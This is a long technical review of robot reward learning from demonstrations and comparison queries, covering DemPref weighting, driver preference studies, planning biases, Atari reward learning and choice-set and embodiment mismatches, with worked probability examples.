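The 2019 experiments used β = 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for answers, the same 1-to-50 ratio as the later defaults of 0.02 and 1. Palan and colleagues say they tuned these settings very little.

The simplified formula depends on β and the features of the demonstrations only through their product, so three identical demonstrations at β = 0.02 produce the same belief as one at β = 0.06. Using more demonstrations that resemble each other therefore amounts to giving them more weight.

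So the harm on Fetch appeared even though the robot already gave demonstrations little weight. A program generated the Fetch demonstrations, so the reasoning for later setting β to 0.2 for noise-free demonstrations would apply to them too. At that value, three demonstrations would have counted as much as thirty at the default. If the prior was off target, that would have made the slowdown considerably worse.

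The ratio of 1 to 50 also makes demonstrations seem less influential than they are. An answer depends on the difference between two trajectories, while a demonstration in the simplified formula contributes its whole feature total, including the offset. In the made-up Fetch run above, the feature list has a length of about 41, so one demonstration can contribute up to 0.1 × 41 = 4.1 to the exponent. An answer about two trajectories whose rewards differ by 1 contributes 5 × 1 = 5 to the log-odds between them. In this example, a demonstration can therefore have nearly as much influence as an answer, even though its coefficient is a fiftieth as large.

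The right value of β also depends on units. If the designer switches from metres to centimetres, every measured distance becomes a hundred times larger, and the same β implies far more trust. A setting of 0.02 that works for one robot may not work for another.

### Keeping the demonstration in the question

Palan and colleagues also proposed Iterated Correction, a way to improve the queries. Their search for a good query could get stuck, just as a search for a good demonstration can, and it sometimes produced two trajectories that were useless to compare. Iterated Correction adds the person's own demonstration to the query as a third option. The person ranks all three trajectories, and the top-ranked one replaces the demonstration in the next query. If there are several demonstrations, the robot keeps them in a pool, draws one at random for each query and replaces it with the top-ranked trajectory.

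The ranking itself helps. In a separate experiment on Driver and Lunar Lander, the robot learned as much from rankings of three trajectories as from choices of the best of five.

To test the whole method on the same two tasks, Palan and colleagues generated 100 demonstrations for each and kept the best and the worst by cosine score. They then ran the robot with one demonstration and 25 queries. With the poor demonstration, the robot without Iterated Correction needed about 20 queries on Lunar Lander and far more than 25 on Driver to match what it learned in 10 queries with Iterated Correction. With the good one, it needed about 15 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Driver. The gain from Iterated Correction was statistically significant in every case except Lunar Lander with the good demonstration.

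Poor demonstrations benefit more because they are easier to improve on. The volume-removal rule favors trajectories that differ from each other. If the stored demonstration is already close to ideal, any better trajectory must resemble it, so the search is unlikely to select one. Some of the overall gain may come from more informative answers, since a ranking of three can carry up to 2.6 bits and a choice between two at most 1, but that wouldn't explain why the gain depends on the quality of the demonstration.

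This idea is promising for correcting a misleading demonstration. In the corridor example, the run that passed too close to bystanders would be one of the options, and the person could rank a wider pass above it. But this works only if at least one of the new trajectories keeps a different distance from people, and the robot still generates those trajectories from its existing belief. Iterated Correction also leaves the demonstration prior unchanged. Palan and colleagues did not run this experiment on Fetch, the task where extra demonstrations did harm.

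### Fifteen people and a physical arm

In the user study, 15 participants, six of whom had experience in robotics, trained a physical Fetch arm with seven joints to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. They steered the arm with a keyboard. Each participant trained it in two ways, with five demonstrations alone and with one demonstration followed by 15 comparison queries. The second method was DemPref without Iterated Correction.

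Palan and colleagues then computed a behaviour from each learned reward in simulation and ran it three times on the real arm, with the objects arranged differently than in training. Participants judged that the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for both), but they did not find it significantly easier to use. One participant said the queries were tricky to understand.

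Palan and colleagues had chosen the numbers of demonstrations and queries so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well with either method. With real people, the two methods performed differently. The obvious explanation is that people's demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones. In support of this, several participants said they struggled to control the arm.

Many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone did not even try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues found that in several cases the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In one test arrangement, the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training, so the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. They describe this as overfitting to the training arrangement and expect more varied training and better features to fix it.

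Using plain distances in the simplified formula would produce the same failure. Each demonstration would raise the weight on distance from the obstacle, as it should, but also the weight on distance from the goal. The arm would then keep away from both, and five demonstrations would have five times the effect of one. We can't tell from the study whether this caused the failure or whether nervous operators really do tend to stay far from the block.

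The study also doesn't establish how many demonstrations are best. One demonstration plus queries beat five demonstrations alone, but the study didn't test five demonstrations followed by 15 queries, so it's unclear whether queries would have corrected what the arm learned from five.

### How many demonstrations to ask for

After the Fetch result, Palan and colleagues used a single demonstration in all their remaining DemPref experiments, because one demonstration reliably improved learning in every task. In the journal version, published in January 2022, Bıyık and colleagues caution about using too many demonstrations and leave it to future research to find the best number and work out which demonstrations help.

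Later that year, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues built *INQUIRE*, a learner that chooses what to request by computing the information gain of four options: a demonstration, a comparison, a correction to a motion it has shown, and a good-or-bad verdict. It keeps the normaliser and estimates it from a random sample of trajectories. When every request was treated as equally burdensome, the learner requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons in all three tasks where demonstrations were possible. It occasionally requested another demonstration, but only on Lunar Lander. On average, it learned better than DemPref did with three demonstrations.

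This fits the advice to stop at one, but the learner stopped because it estimated that a second demonstration would add little information. Potential harm played no part in that decision and couldn't have, because the simulated teacher always returned the best trajectory in its own random sample. The learner used a β of 20 for every kind of request, though Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback will be worse and suggest a separate β for each kind. The comparison with DemPref also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of demonstrations, because that version of DemPref chose its queries by volume removal.

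## Drivers, game players and short-sighted planners whose behaviour is not what they want

On the Fetch arm, poor control or a poor search could distort the demonstrations. People who control a system well can also demonstrate something they don't want, because of a habit, a shortcut or a failure to look far enough ahead. These errors are hard to spot because the demonstrations look smooth and are consistent with each other.

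### Drivers who want a more cautious car

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people want to be driven the way they drive. After a short practice, 15 students with driving licences each drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, they rode as passengers through two expressway tasks with lane changes and two city junctions from the same route.

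Participants experienced each task in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Nobody knew that their own driving was among them. In pilot tests, some people had recognised their own driving by the jitter from the oversensitive steering, so Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble, without altering the distances between cars. Participants rated each ride for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would want it every day. Basu and colleagues also scored each style's defensiveness by averaging measurements such as following distance and speed through a junction.

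On average, the students' favourite style was more defensive than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks when each was analysed separately. On one expressway task, students on average preferred a less defensive style than their own, because several had driven even more cautiously than the defensive car. One of them watched a replay of their own driving and said it left more room than they would have.

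The p-value probably overstates the evidence. The test treated about 60 choices as independent, but they came from only 15 people. They also had only four driving styles to choose from, so someone who wanted slightly more room than they usually leave may have had to pick a car that left far more.

Participants were also poor judges of their own driving. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the style they believed was closest to their own (r = 0.86), but that belief correlated only weakly with how they had actually driven (r = 0.40). Depending on the task, 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their own style. So a designer can't solve the problem by asking people whether the car should drive like them, because many would say yes and then not recognise the car's driving as their own.

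In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) used a simulator that physically moves, which the earlier study lacked. They trained a neural network to imitate each driver, and 24 people each rode with the imitation of their own driving and with more aggressive and more cautious versions of it. More than 20 per cent preferred the aggressive version and more than 25 per cent the cautious one. People who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive car as more competent and trustworthy than the imitation, contrary to earlier findings that aggressive drivers want a calmer car. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but it suggests that adding a fixed amount of caution to everyone's demonstrations would make the car worse for some people.

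### What a robot would learn from a driving habit

Suppose a driver habitually follows the car in front with a gap of one second, but as a passenger would like two. The robot considers gaps of one, two and three seconds and two candidate rewards, one for each of the gaps the driver might want. Each reward is minus the squared difference between the actual gap and the wanted one. (This is still a weighted sum of features, with the gap and its square as the features, plus a constant that cancels.) With β = 1 and the normaliser included, the probability of demonstrating a one-second gap is

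- if the person wants one second: 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.02) = 0.72
- if the person wants two seconds: 0.37 / (0.37 + 1 + 0.37) = 0.21

One stretch of road therefore makes the wrong reward 3.4 times as plausible as the right one. Five stretches make it about 460 times as plausible, although all five come from a single habit.

The comparison that would expose the error shows two rides on the same road at the same speed, one with a one-second gap and one with a two-second gap. Each answer in favour of the longer gap multiplies the odds of the right reward by 2.7, so it takes seven such answers in a row to make the right reward more likely than the wrong one. But the expected information from the first such question is only about 0.0015 bits, so the robot will first ask about almost anything else it is unsure of.

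The person also has to answer as a passenger. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. A one-second gap may suit someone who controls the brake, in which case the driver has made no mistake. The demonstration is then good evidence of how that person likes to drive, but the robot uses it as evidence of how they like to be driven.

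### The short-sighted planner

Nobody knows a real driver's true reward, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose rewards they chose themselves. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning, in which the value of a position is the immediate reward plus the value of the best position that can follow. They changed one part of the equation at a time to produce eight departures from perfect planning, including optimism, random error and several kinds of short-sightedness.

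One example uses a small grid of ice with two rewards, one near and one far. A person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't see the far reward and walks to the near one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann behaviour concludes that the near reward can't be worth much less than the far one.

A simplified version shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, and ignore slipping on the ice. The robot knows that each reward is a whole number from 0 to 4, so there are 25 combinations, and it starts by giving each a probability of 4 per cent. It treats the walk as a Boltzmann choice between the two destinations with β = 1. The probability that the person walks to the near reward is then

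- for the true combination (near 1, far 4): e¹ / (e¹ + e⁴) = 0.047
- for the reverse (near 4, far 1): e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.953

After one walk, the reverse is 20 times as plausible as the truth, and the probability of the truth falls from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent. After three identical walks, the probability of the truth is about 1 in 66,000.

A robot that knows the person plans only four steps ahead learns much less from the walk. It can rule out the five combinations in which the near reward is worth nothing, which raises the probability it assigns to the true combination from 4 to 5 per cent. The walk gives it no evidence about the far reward, so further walks don't mislead it.

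A comparison can correct the first robot because the person no longer has to plan. If the robot shows both complete routes, the person can see that the far one ends at a larger reward. Choosing it favours the truth over the reverse by 20 to 1, which is enough to cancel the evidence from one walk. But if the robot shows only the first four steps, the far route appears to lead to no reward.

Chan and colleagues compared the right model of each bias with a default Boltzmann model (β = 10) on 20 small, randomly generated planning problems. They scored the robot by log loss, which is low when it gives the true reward a high probability. Using the wrong model harmed the robot's inference far more than the biases themselves did. Sometimes the robot would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its original belief, as in the grid example above. A simulated merging task with short-sighted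 drivers gave a similar result.

A bias can even help the robot learn, if the robot models it correctly. In the merging task, the robot had to work out which of four equally likely weights a driver placed on speed, which takes 2 bits of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they valued speed, so the robot learned less than 0.01 bits. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, so the robot learned about 1 bit.

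The robot was given the exact number of steps these drivers planned ahead, which would not be available for a real person. A roughly correct model may be enough, though. In many cases, a robot that modelled the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one with the default model. So did a robot that modelled people as valuing later rewards gradually less, when they actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

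People may also change their behaviour as they learn the task. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who were still learning their way around a similar grid. After 181 demonstrations, a robot that assumed they already knew the grid gave the true reward a probability barely above its initial 4 per cent. The earliest demonstrations were the most misleading. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording them. However, practice won't remove a habit that the person already has.

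### An expert whom the agent could beat

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations and comparisons on nine video games. They replaced the features and weights with a neural network that computes a reward from screen images. An expert game tester provided the demonstrations. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, making up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In most experiments the annotator was a program that used the game score, which the playing agent never saw.

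The agent began by imitating the expert's demonstrations, and a permanent term in its training continued to favour the expert's actions. In some experiments, Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations to create comparisons without asking anyone to judge them. They paired each clip in the first batch of agent play with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's clip as preferred. That batch had 500 real comparisons of two clips each, so this added 1,000 automatic ones. These made up two thirds of the data in the reward network's first round of training, but only 13 per cent of the final total.

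Many automatic labels could be wrong even when the expert is good. If neither clip contains any scoring, the program that reads the score would rate the clips equally, but the automatic label still favours the expert's clip. The network may then learn to reward anything that distinguishes the expert's screen from the agent's.

The average scores below come from training with all 6,800 comparisons. The last column includes both imitation and automatic labels.

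| Game | Expert | Agent without demonstrations | Agent with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

In Breakout, players use a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The best strategy is to open a tunnel and let the ball bounce around behind the wall, but the expert demonstrator never did this. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that the automatic labels hurt the agent because the demonstrations were poor. In Enduro, a racing game, the demonstrations hurt the agent even without automatic labels. More comparisons improved the score only when the agent had no demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations counteracted the comparisons.

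The Pong expert was weak and lost on average, but the agent learned to win with or without the demonstrations. In Seaquest, demonstrations from a strong expert didn't help. Each setup had only three runs and the Breakout scores varied widely, so small differences mean little. The demonstrations were essential in the games that are hardest to explore. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone.

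These experiments show that demonstrations can hold an agent back even when the choice of questions doesn't depend on them. Because the program picked clips at random, they don't test whether a wrong start leads to bad questions. Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing out the imitation term during training, which raised the score in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes two later methods with neural rewards that tried to get more out of imperfect demonstrations. T-REX learns from demonstrations ranked roughly by quality and can outperform the best of them. D-REX creates the ranking itself by disturbing a copy of the demonstrator's behaviour. A ranking helps if the demonstrations differ in the respect that matters. If a driver follows too closely in every demonstration, ranking them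 gives no evidence about how large the gap should be.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* introduces LEOPARD, a method that trains on demonstrations and comparisons together instead of one after the other. In all four simulated tasks, it beat the usual approach of demonstrations followed by comparisons. It can also use failed attempts that a person has labelled as failures. But it assumes that every positive demonstration is better than anything the agent has done or will do, which becomes false once the agent outperforms the demonstrator, as it did in Enduro. The experiments don't show how much this matters, because the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward.

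### Could the behaviour be right and the answers wrong?

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, an approach called revealed preference. On this view, someone who follows other cars closely every day wants to drive that way, and choosing the cautious car in a study doesn't show otherwise. A robot that trusted people's answers over their demonstrations would then be replacing good evidence with bad.

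The driving study can't rule this out, because its participants rated rides in a simulator, where a cautious car didn't make anyone late for work. Someone who praises the two-second gap there might switch it off on a real commute. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *what driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars* describes a survey of 352 people that suggested cars should drive like a less aggressive version of human drivers. Surveys like this have an even greater problem, because those people described their own driving from memory, and Basu and colleagues found that people often can't recognise their own driving even when they experience it.

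But the objection holds only if driving and being driven are the same choice. Even if every action reveals a true preference, the way a person drives reveals a preference about driving. The ratings are at least about being driven, which is the relevant activity.

The simulations by Chan and colleagues avoid the dispute by fixing the true reward in advance. They show that behaviour can mislead a robot if people have such biases, but not that real people have them. Someone who walks to the near reward may be short-sighted or may care little about anything that takes longer to reach, and the walk is the same in both cases. Chan and colleagues say they used simulated people partly for this reason, since an experimenter with wrong assumptions about someone's biases would also get that person's preferences wrong.

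In the Atari experiments, both the demonstrations and the comparisons were flawed when judged by the game score. The expert missed the best strategy in Breakout. When human contractors replaced the program as annotators, they mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. Some of their errors were consistent. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. The experiments cannot show whether the contractors wanted exactly what they chose or were trying to teach the agent good technique.

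Comparisons would still be useful even if the objection were right and every demonstration were perfect. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that error-free comparisons between all possible trajectories narrow down the reward further than error-free demonstrations do. A perfect demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as the alternatives, whereas comparisons also rank the alternatives against each other. A robot needs that ranking when the best option is unavailable, for example when traffic is too dense for a self-driving car to keep the gap its passenger would like.

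## Demonstrators who could not do what the robot assumes they could

The driver who follows too closely could have left a longer gap, but other demonstrators cannot show what they want because the arm is too stiff, the joystick too coarse or the table too wide. Roboticists call it an embodiment mismatch when the demonstrator's body or controls allow different movements from the robot's. In reward learning, this leads to an error about the choice set, which is the set of behaviours the robot assumes the person could have chosen. If that set includes behaviours the person could not perform, reach or see, the robot infers that the person rejected them.

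*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a supermarket shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them, although a cheaper and larger pack is on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

### A stiff wrist, step by step

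Suppose a person guides a robot arm by hand to carry a part past a box. They want the shortest route, which passes 10 cm from the box. That route and another at 20 cm both require a sharp turn of the arm's wrist, which is too stiff to turn by hand. The person can manage only the routes at 30 cm and 40 cm, and chooses the one at 30 cm.

The robot considers two rewards, equally likely at the start. Under "short", every extra 10 cm of clearance costs 1 unit because it lengthens the route. Under "distance", every extra 10 cm earns 1 unit. The robot's motors turn the wrist easily, so it assumes that all four routes were available. With β = 1, the probability of the 30 cm demonstration is

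- under "short": e⁻³ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.087
- under "distance": e³ / (e¹ + e² + e³ + e⁴) = 0.237

The demonstration makes the wrong reward 2.7 times as plausible as the right one. If the robot knew that the person could manage only the two wider routes, it would calculate

- under "short": e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.731
- under "distance": e³ / (e³ + e⁴) = 0.269

The odds are again 2.7 to 1, but they now favor the truth, because the denominator has changed even though the person did the same thing in both cases.

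A designer could make the error worse by leaving out the 40 cm route because they think nobody would take such a detour. Then 30 cm is the widest route the robot considers, and the demonstration looks like the choice of someone who wants as much distance as possible. The probabilities become 0.090 and 0.665, so the wrong reward is 7.4 times as plausible as the correct one.

The wrist is just as stiff on the next attempt, so the person swings wide again, and each repeat multiplies the odds in favour of "distance" by the same factor. After five demonstrations, they are 148 to 1 if the robot considers four routes and about 22,000 to 1 if it considers three. A second demonstrator wouldn't help much. Habits differ from person to person, but a colleague using the same arm would face the same stiffness and probably swing wide too.

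A comparison query avoids this problem because the robot performs both motions and the person only has to watch and choose. If the robot shows the 10 cm and 30 cm routes, each answer in favour of the closer one multiplies the odds of "short" by 7.4. Three of these answers outweigh the odds of 148 to 1 against "short" in the milder case, and six outweigh the odds of 22,000 to 1 in the worse one. But the robot expects to gain only 0.015 bits from the first question in the milder case and 0.0001 bits in the worse one, so it has little reason to ask.

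### Which errors about the choice set do harm

Freedman and colleagues compare the set of behaviours the person could show with the set the robot assumes they could. They sort the possible errors by how the two sets overlap and by whether the person could have shown the best behaviour across both sets. They leave out cases where the person does something the robot assumed was impossible, because the robot can detect the contradiction and fall back on a safe default.

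Freedman and colleagues tested five classes of error in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, where the robot had to infer how much a person minded lava and how much they minded taking longer. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration in their real choice set. For each class, they drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid, making 24 trials. They measured regret as the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so negative regret means the error helped.

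| Class | Could the person show the best behaviour? | The robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Omits some real options and includes impossible ones | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Omits some real options and includes impossible ones | 2.06 |

When the person could show the best behaviour, the errors did almost no harm on average. For A1 and A2, this is because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns an A1 case into an A2 case with equal and opposite regret, so the average over the two classes is zero if both orders are equally likely. Individual errors can still do harm, and real designers may well err more often in one direction.

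The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to how well the robot did. The B3 mean comes largely from a few trials with very high regret. The worst, at 24.7, accounts for half of the mean. With so few trials, the ranking of the other four classes is uncertain.

The disasters can happen when the demonstration is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, the person has only two routes, both poor, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contains that route along with others that are shorter and cross less lava. The person seems to have rejected these better routes, so the robot infers that they like lava and long journeys, the opposite of the truth. The demonstration can be the worst option only in B3. In A3 it is the best option in both sets, and in B2 the robot's set also contains whatever the person really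 rejected, which is worse than the demonstration. The stiff wrist is a B2 case when the robot considers four routes and a B3 case when the designer removes the 40 cm detour.

Overlooking an option can also have this effect. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal", and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot also considered a better route, which avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The resulting regret was 0.67.

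### What people manage to show

Several recent experiments measured how the method of demonstrating affects the demonstration. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm three tasks by guiding it, using a joystick and making hand gestures in the air. The robot then replayed the 168 demonstrations, for a total of more than 600 replays. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded and the average length of a demonstration.

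| Task | Guided by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | 88% (17 s) | 99% (26 s) | 93% (38 s) |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83% (20 s) | 80% (39 s) | 72% (42 s) |
| Wrap a cable | 58% (24 s) | 53% (65 s) | 49% (75 s) |

Most failures came from errors such as slipping grasps and poor alignment. Few came from misunderstanding the task, so people generally knew what they wanted but failed to show it. Vanc and colleagues add that someone guiding a robot arm must watch the whole arm, not just the gripper, and can leave it in a position that suits the current movement but not the next one.

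Demonstrators cannot guide a robot along some paths at all. In the experiments of *A Unified Dynamic Force Guidance Framework for Performance-Optimized Kinesthetic Teaching* (2026), ordinary hand-guiding along two of three test paths ran into a singularity, a position near which small movements of the gripper require very fast joint movements. This triggered the robot's protection mode and ended the demonstration. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) describes straight lines and abrupt changes of direction as hard to guide accurately on a jointed arm. A robot that assumes the demonstrator rejected such paths makes the same mistake as with the stiff wrist.

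What demonstrators can see also affects what they demonstrate. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) reports on novices who remotely steered a robot hand to put a mug in a box. They succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts with the ordinary display and 441 of 600 with one that highlighted key points on the hand. With the clearer display, they turned the hand less but moved it about as far. If a reward included a feature for rotation, changing the display could therefore change the weight inferred for that feature, even though the person's goal was the same.

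In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) model the interface as a filter between what a person intends and what the robot records, and note that joystick-style controllers make straight lines easy. They compared hand-guiding with two kinds of remote control. In one task, the best way to turn a glass upside down took the arm close to its joint limits. Hand-guided paths overlapped closely there, while remotely controlled paths spread widely. The imitation policy trained on hand-guided data also performed better on this task. For a reward learner, though, the close overlap may mean either that the person cares about following that exact path or that the joint limits left hardly any other.

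This ambiguity is a problem for methods that treat consistency as a sign that the person cares about a feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lists physical difficulty among the reasons people neglect a feature, but treats a feature that varies little across demonstrations as well specified. A person with a stiff wrist would pass 30 cm from the box every time and appear to have a strong preference for that distance.

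A person who demonstrates a task by guiding a robot's arm may not be able to move it to every position it can reach. Hand-guiding is known for avoiding embodiment mismatch, and *Effectiveness of bimanual kinesthetic teaching through different controller settings* argues that it does, because the demonstration is already adapted to the robot's body and nobody has to translate a human movement into a robot one. This ensures only that the arm can reach the positions it recorded.

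Recording a person's own hand movements creates the opposite problem, because the recordings can contain movements the robot cannot reproduce. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) identifies these movements by comparing the recordings with what the robot has managed to do itself. A hand-guided demonstration, however, contains only movements the robot can make, so nothing in it shows that the person wanted a different one.

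These experiments measured successful attempts, successful replays or movement quality, not learned reward weights. They show that demonstrations depend on the interface, but how much error this causes in the learned reward is unknown.

### Assuming that the person can do less

Since the robot will get the choice set (the motions it assumes the person could have made) wrong anyway, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, propose making it too small on purpose. In their example, a person steers an assistive arm with a joystick and wants it to carry coffee upright, but spills at least 75 per cent of the coffee every time. A robot that compares this demonstration with every possible motion, including perfectly level ones, concludes that the person wants to spill coffee. If it compares the demonstration only with clumsier attempts, which spill more, it concludes that the person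 wants the cup upright.

They prove that when a person always picks the best option they have, a robot that overestimates the choice set can become certain of the wrong reward, while a robot that underestimates it can at worst learn nothing. This is because the person's choice is still the best under their true reward after other options are removed, so that reward still explains the choice well. In the box example, a robot that considers only the demonstrated route gives it a probability of 1 under both rewards, so its belief doesn't change.

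The robot can't wait for people to reveal their limits, because people try to give good demonstrations. Suppose a person with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it right over. Even after 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen the worse option is at most 29 per cent. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate alternatives from each demonstration by adding small random deviations, using fewer joystick commands, or holding each command more steadily.

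They tested the method with ten students, who steered a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. Each of the three tasks had a built-in obstacle to a good demonstration. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. After three to five demonstrations per task, the robot's estimated weights were closer to the true ones than with either a standard method that assumed people could do anything or random deviations alone. The study is small, and the method has settings that may need tuning for each environment.

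Freedman and colleagues instead suggest a large choice set, because it makes the harmless A2 more likely and the harmful B3 less likely. This makes sense if the person could have shown the best behaviour. With the stiff wrist they could not, and enlarging the set from three routes to four only reduces the odds in favour of the wrong reward from 7.4 to 2.7. If the robot's set contains only what the person can do, the error is by definition an A1 case, which had a mean regret of only 0.04. The argument for a small set is therefore stronger for physical limits, and the experiments by Freedman and colleagues lend it some support.

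The two papers also report different effects on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too small a set of options makes the robot underconfident, and their simulations show the same. Freedman and colleagues report that the robot tended to be overconfident in A1. Both results are possible because the proof assumes a person who never errs. Suppose reward X scores the demonstration 2 and an alternative 0, while reward Y reverses those scores. With β = 1, meaning the person sometimes errs, the demonstration favours X by 7.4 to 1. If the person also had a third option, worth 2 under X and 0 under Y, a robot that overlooks it is too sure of X. The correct odds are only 4.4 to 1, because someone with reward X could just as easily have picked that option.

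The robot can also go wrong by underestimating what a demonstrator can do. If someone could turn the wrist but deliberately kept 30 cm away, the robot would treat them like someone who couldn't. It would compare their demonstration only with the 40 cm detour and count it as evidence for the short route. The robot can't tell these two people apart from the motion alone, but it could by asking about the 10 cm route.

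### Physical teaching followed by questions

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a learner that takes hand-guided demonstrations, pushes that correct part of a motion, and comparisons. It makes slightly altered copies of each demonstration and trains three neural networks, without predefined features, to score the original above the copies. Corrections and comparisons train the same networks. The robot treats the three networks as candidate reward functions and chooses its questions by information gain.

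In a study with 15 people and a seven-joint arm, participants gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. In all three tasks, the learned behaviour had lower average regret than the behaviour three rival methods learned from the same number of inputs, though not every difference was statistically significant.

Mehta and Losey also tested their learner against DemPref with 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. DemPref did better when it had all three relevant features, but when it lacked one, its behaviour got worse with more answers because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two. So questions can correct a physical mismatch only if the learner can represent what the person could not show.

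The simulated teachers in these tests gave noisy inputs that were on average better than the alternatives, and none had a persistent bias. Mehta and Losey acknowledge this limitation and describe someone who cannot reach across a table, so every demonstration stops short, but who can still compare two motions that go all the way. They suggest that the robot could learn which kinds of feedback are biased, but leave this to future work. The journal version, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences* (2024), does the same.

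It is hard to predict how their learner would handle the stiff wrist. Some altered copies would pass slightly closer to the box and others slightly further away, and the networks would learn to give 30 cm a higher score than either, which would favor the detour. But the demonstrations contain no direct evidence about a route at 10 cm, so the three networks might disagree about it, in which case the robot would ask.

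A later method, *StROL* (Mehta et al., 2023), adjusts the robot's learning rule in advance so that a wider range of noisy and suboptimal inputs leads to the right reward. It outperformed the methods it was compared with when it had either an accurate prior or an accurate model of the person. A robot misled by a demonstrator's stiff wrist has neither unless the designer knows about the wrist.

No published study appears to have measured a mismatch between what demonstrators can do and what the robot assumes they can do, and then tested whether comparison questions correct the resulting error. The DemPref user study came close, because its participants struggled with a keyboard before answering questions, but it didn't measure how much the keyboard distorted their demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey imposed known physical limits but didn't ask questions, and Mehta and Losey's study, which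 did, imposed no such limits. A study combining these two designs could restrict what people can demonstrate, let the robot choose the comparisons, and count how many it takes to undo the error.

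## Carrying a cup past a laptop when the demonstrations neglect the laptop

A person with full control of a robot arm can still leave something out of a demonstration, because they can't attend to everything at once. Suppose they guide the arm by hand to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything. They also want the cup to stay well away from a laptop, but they aren't thinking about that, so the cup passes 10 cm from the laptop on one run and 30 cm from it on the next. The robot learns to keep the cup upright but carries it too close to the laptop.

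Merker and colleagues developed two methods for this problem in 2026. In the first, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot identifies the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations of them. In the second, published in October, the robot asks comparison queries instead, and it repairs the demonstration prior before choosing its first query. Both papers call a feature underspecified when it matters to the person but the person did not control it carefully in the demonstrations.

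### Why indifference and inattention look the same

The basic Boltzmann model has one rationality coefficient, so the robot assumes that the person took equal care over every feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own coefficient:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖΦₖ(ξ))

A high βᵢ means that the demonstrations reliably reflect what the person wants from feature i, while βᵢ = 0 means that they give no information about it.

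The robot can learn only the product βᵢwᵢ from the demonstrations. For the laptop, this product is zero if the person doesn't care about it (wᵢ = 0), but also if they care a great deal and weren't paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0). Both explanations predict the same demonstrations, so the robot can't learn which one is right by collecting more of them.

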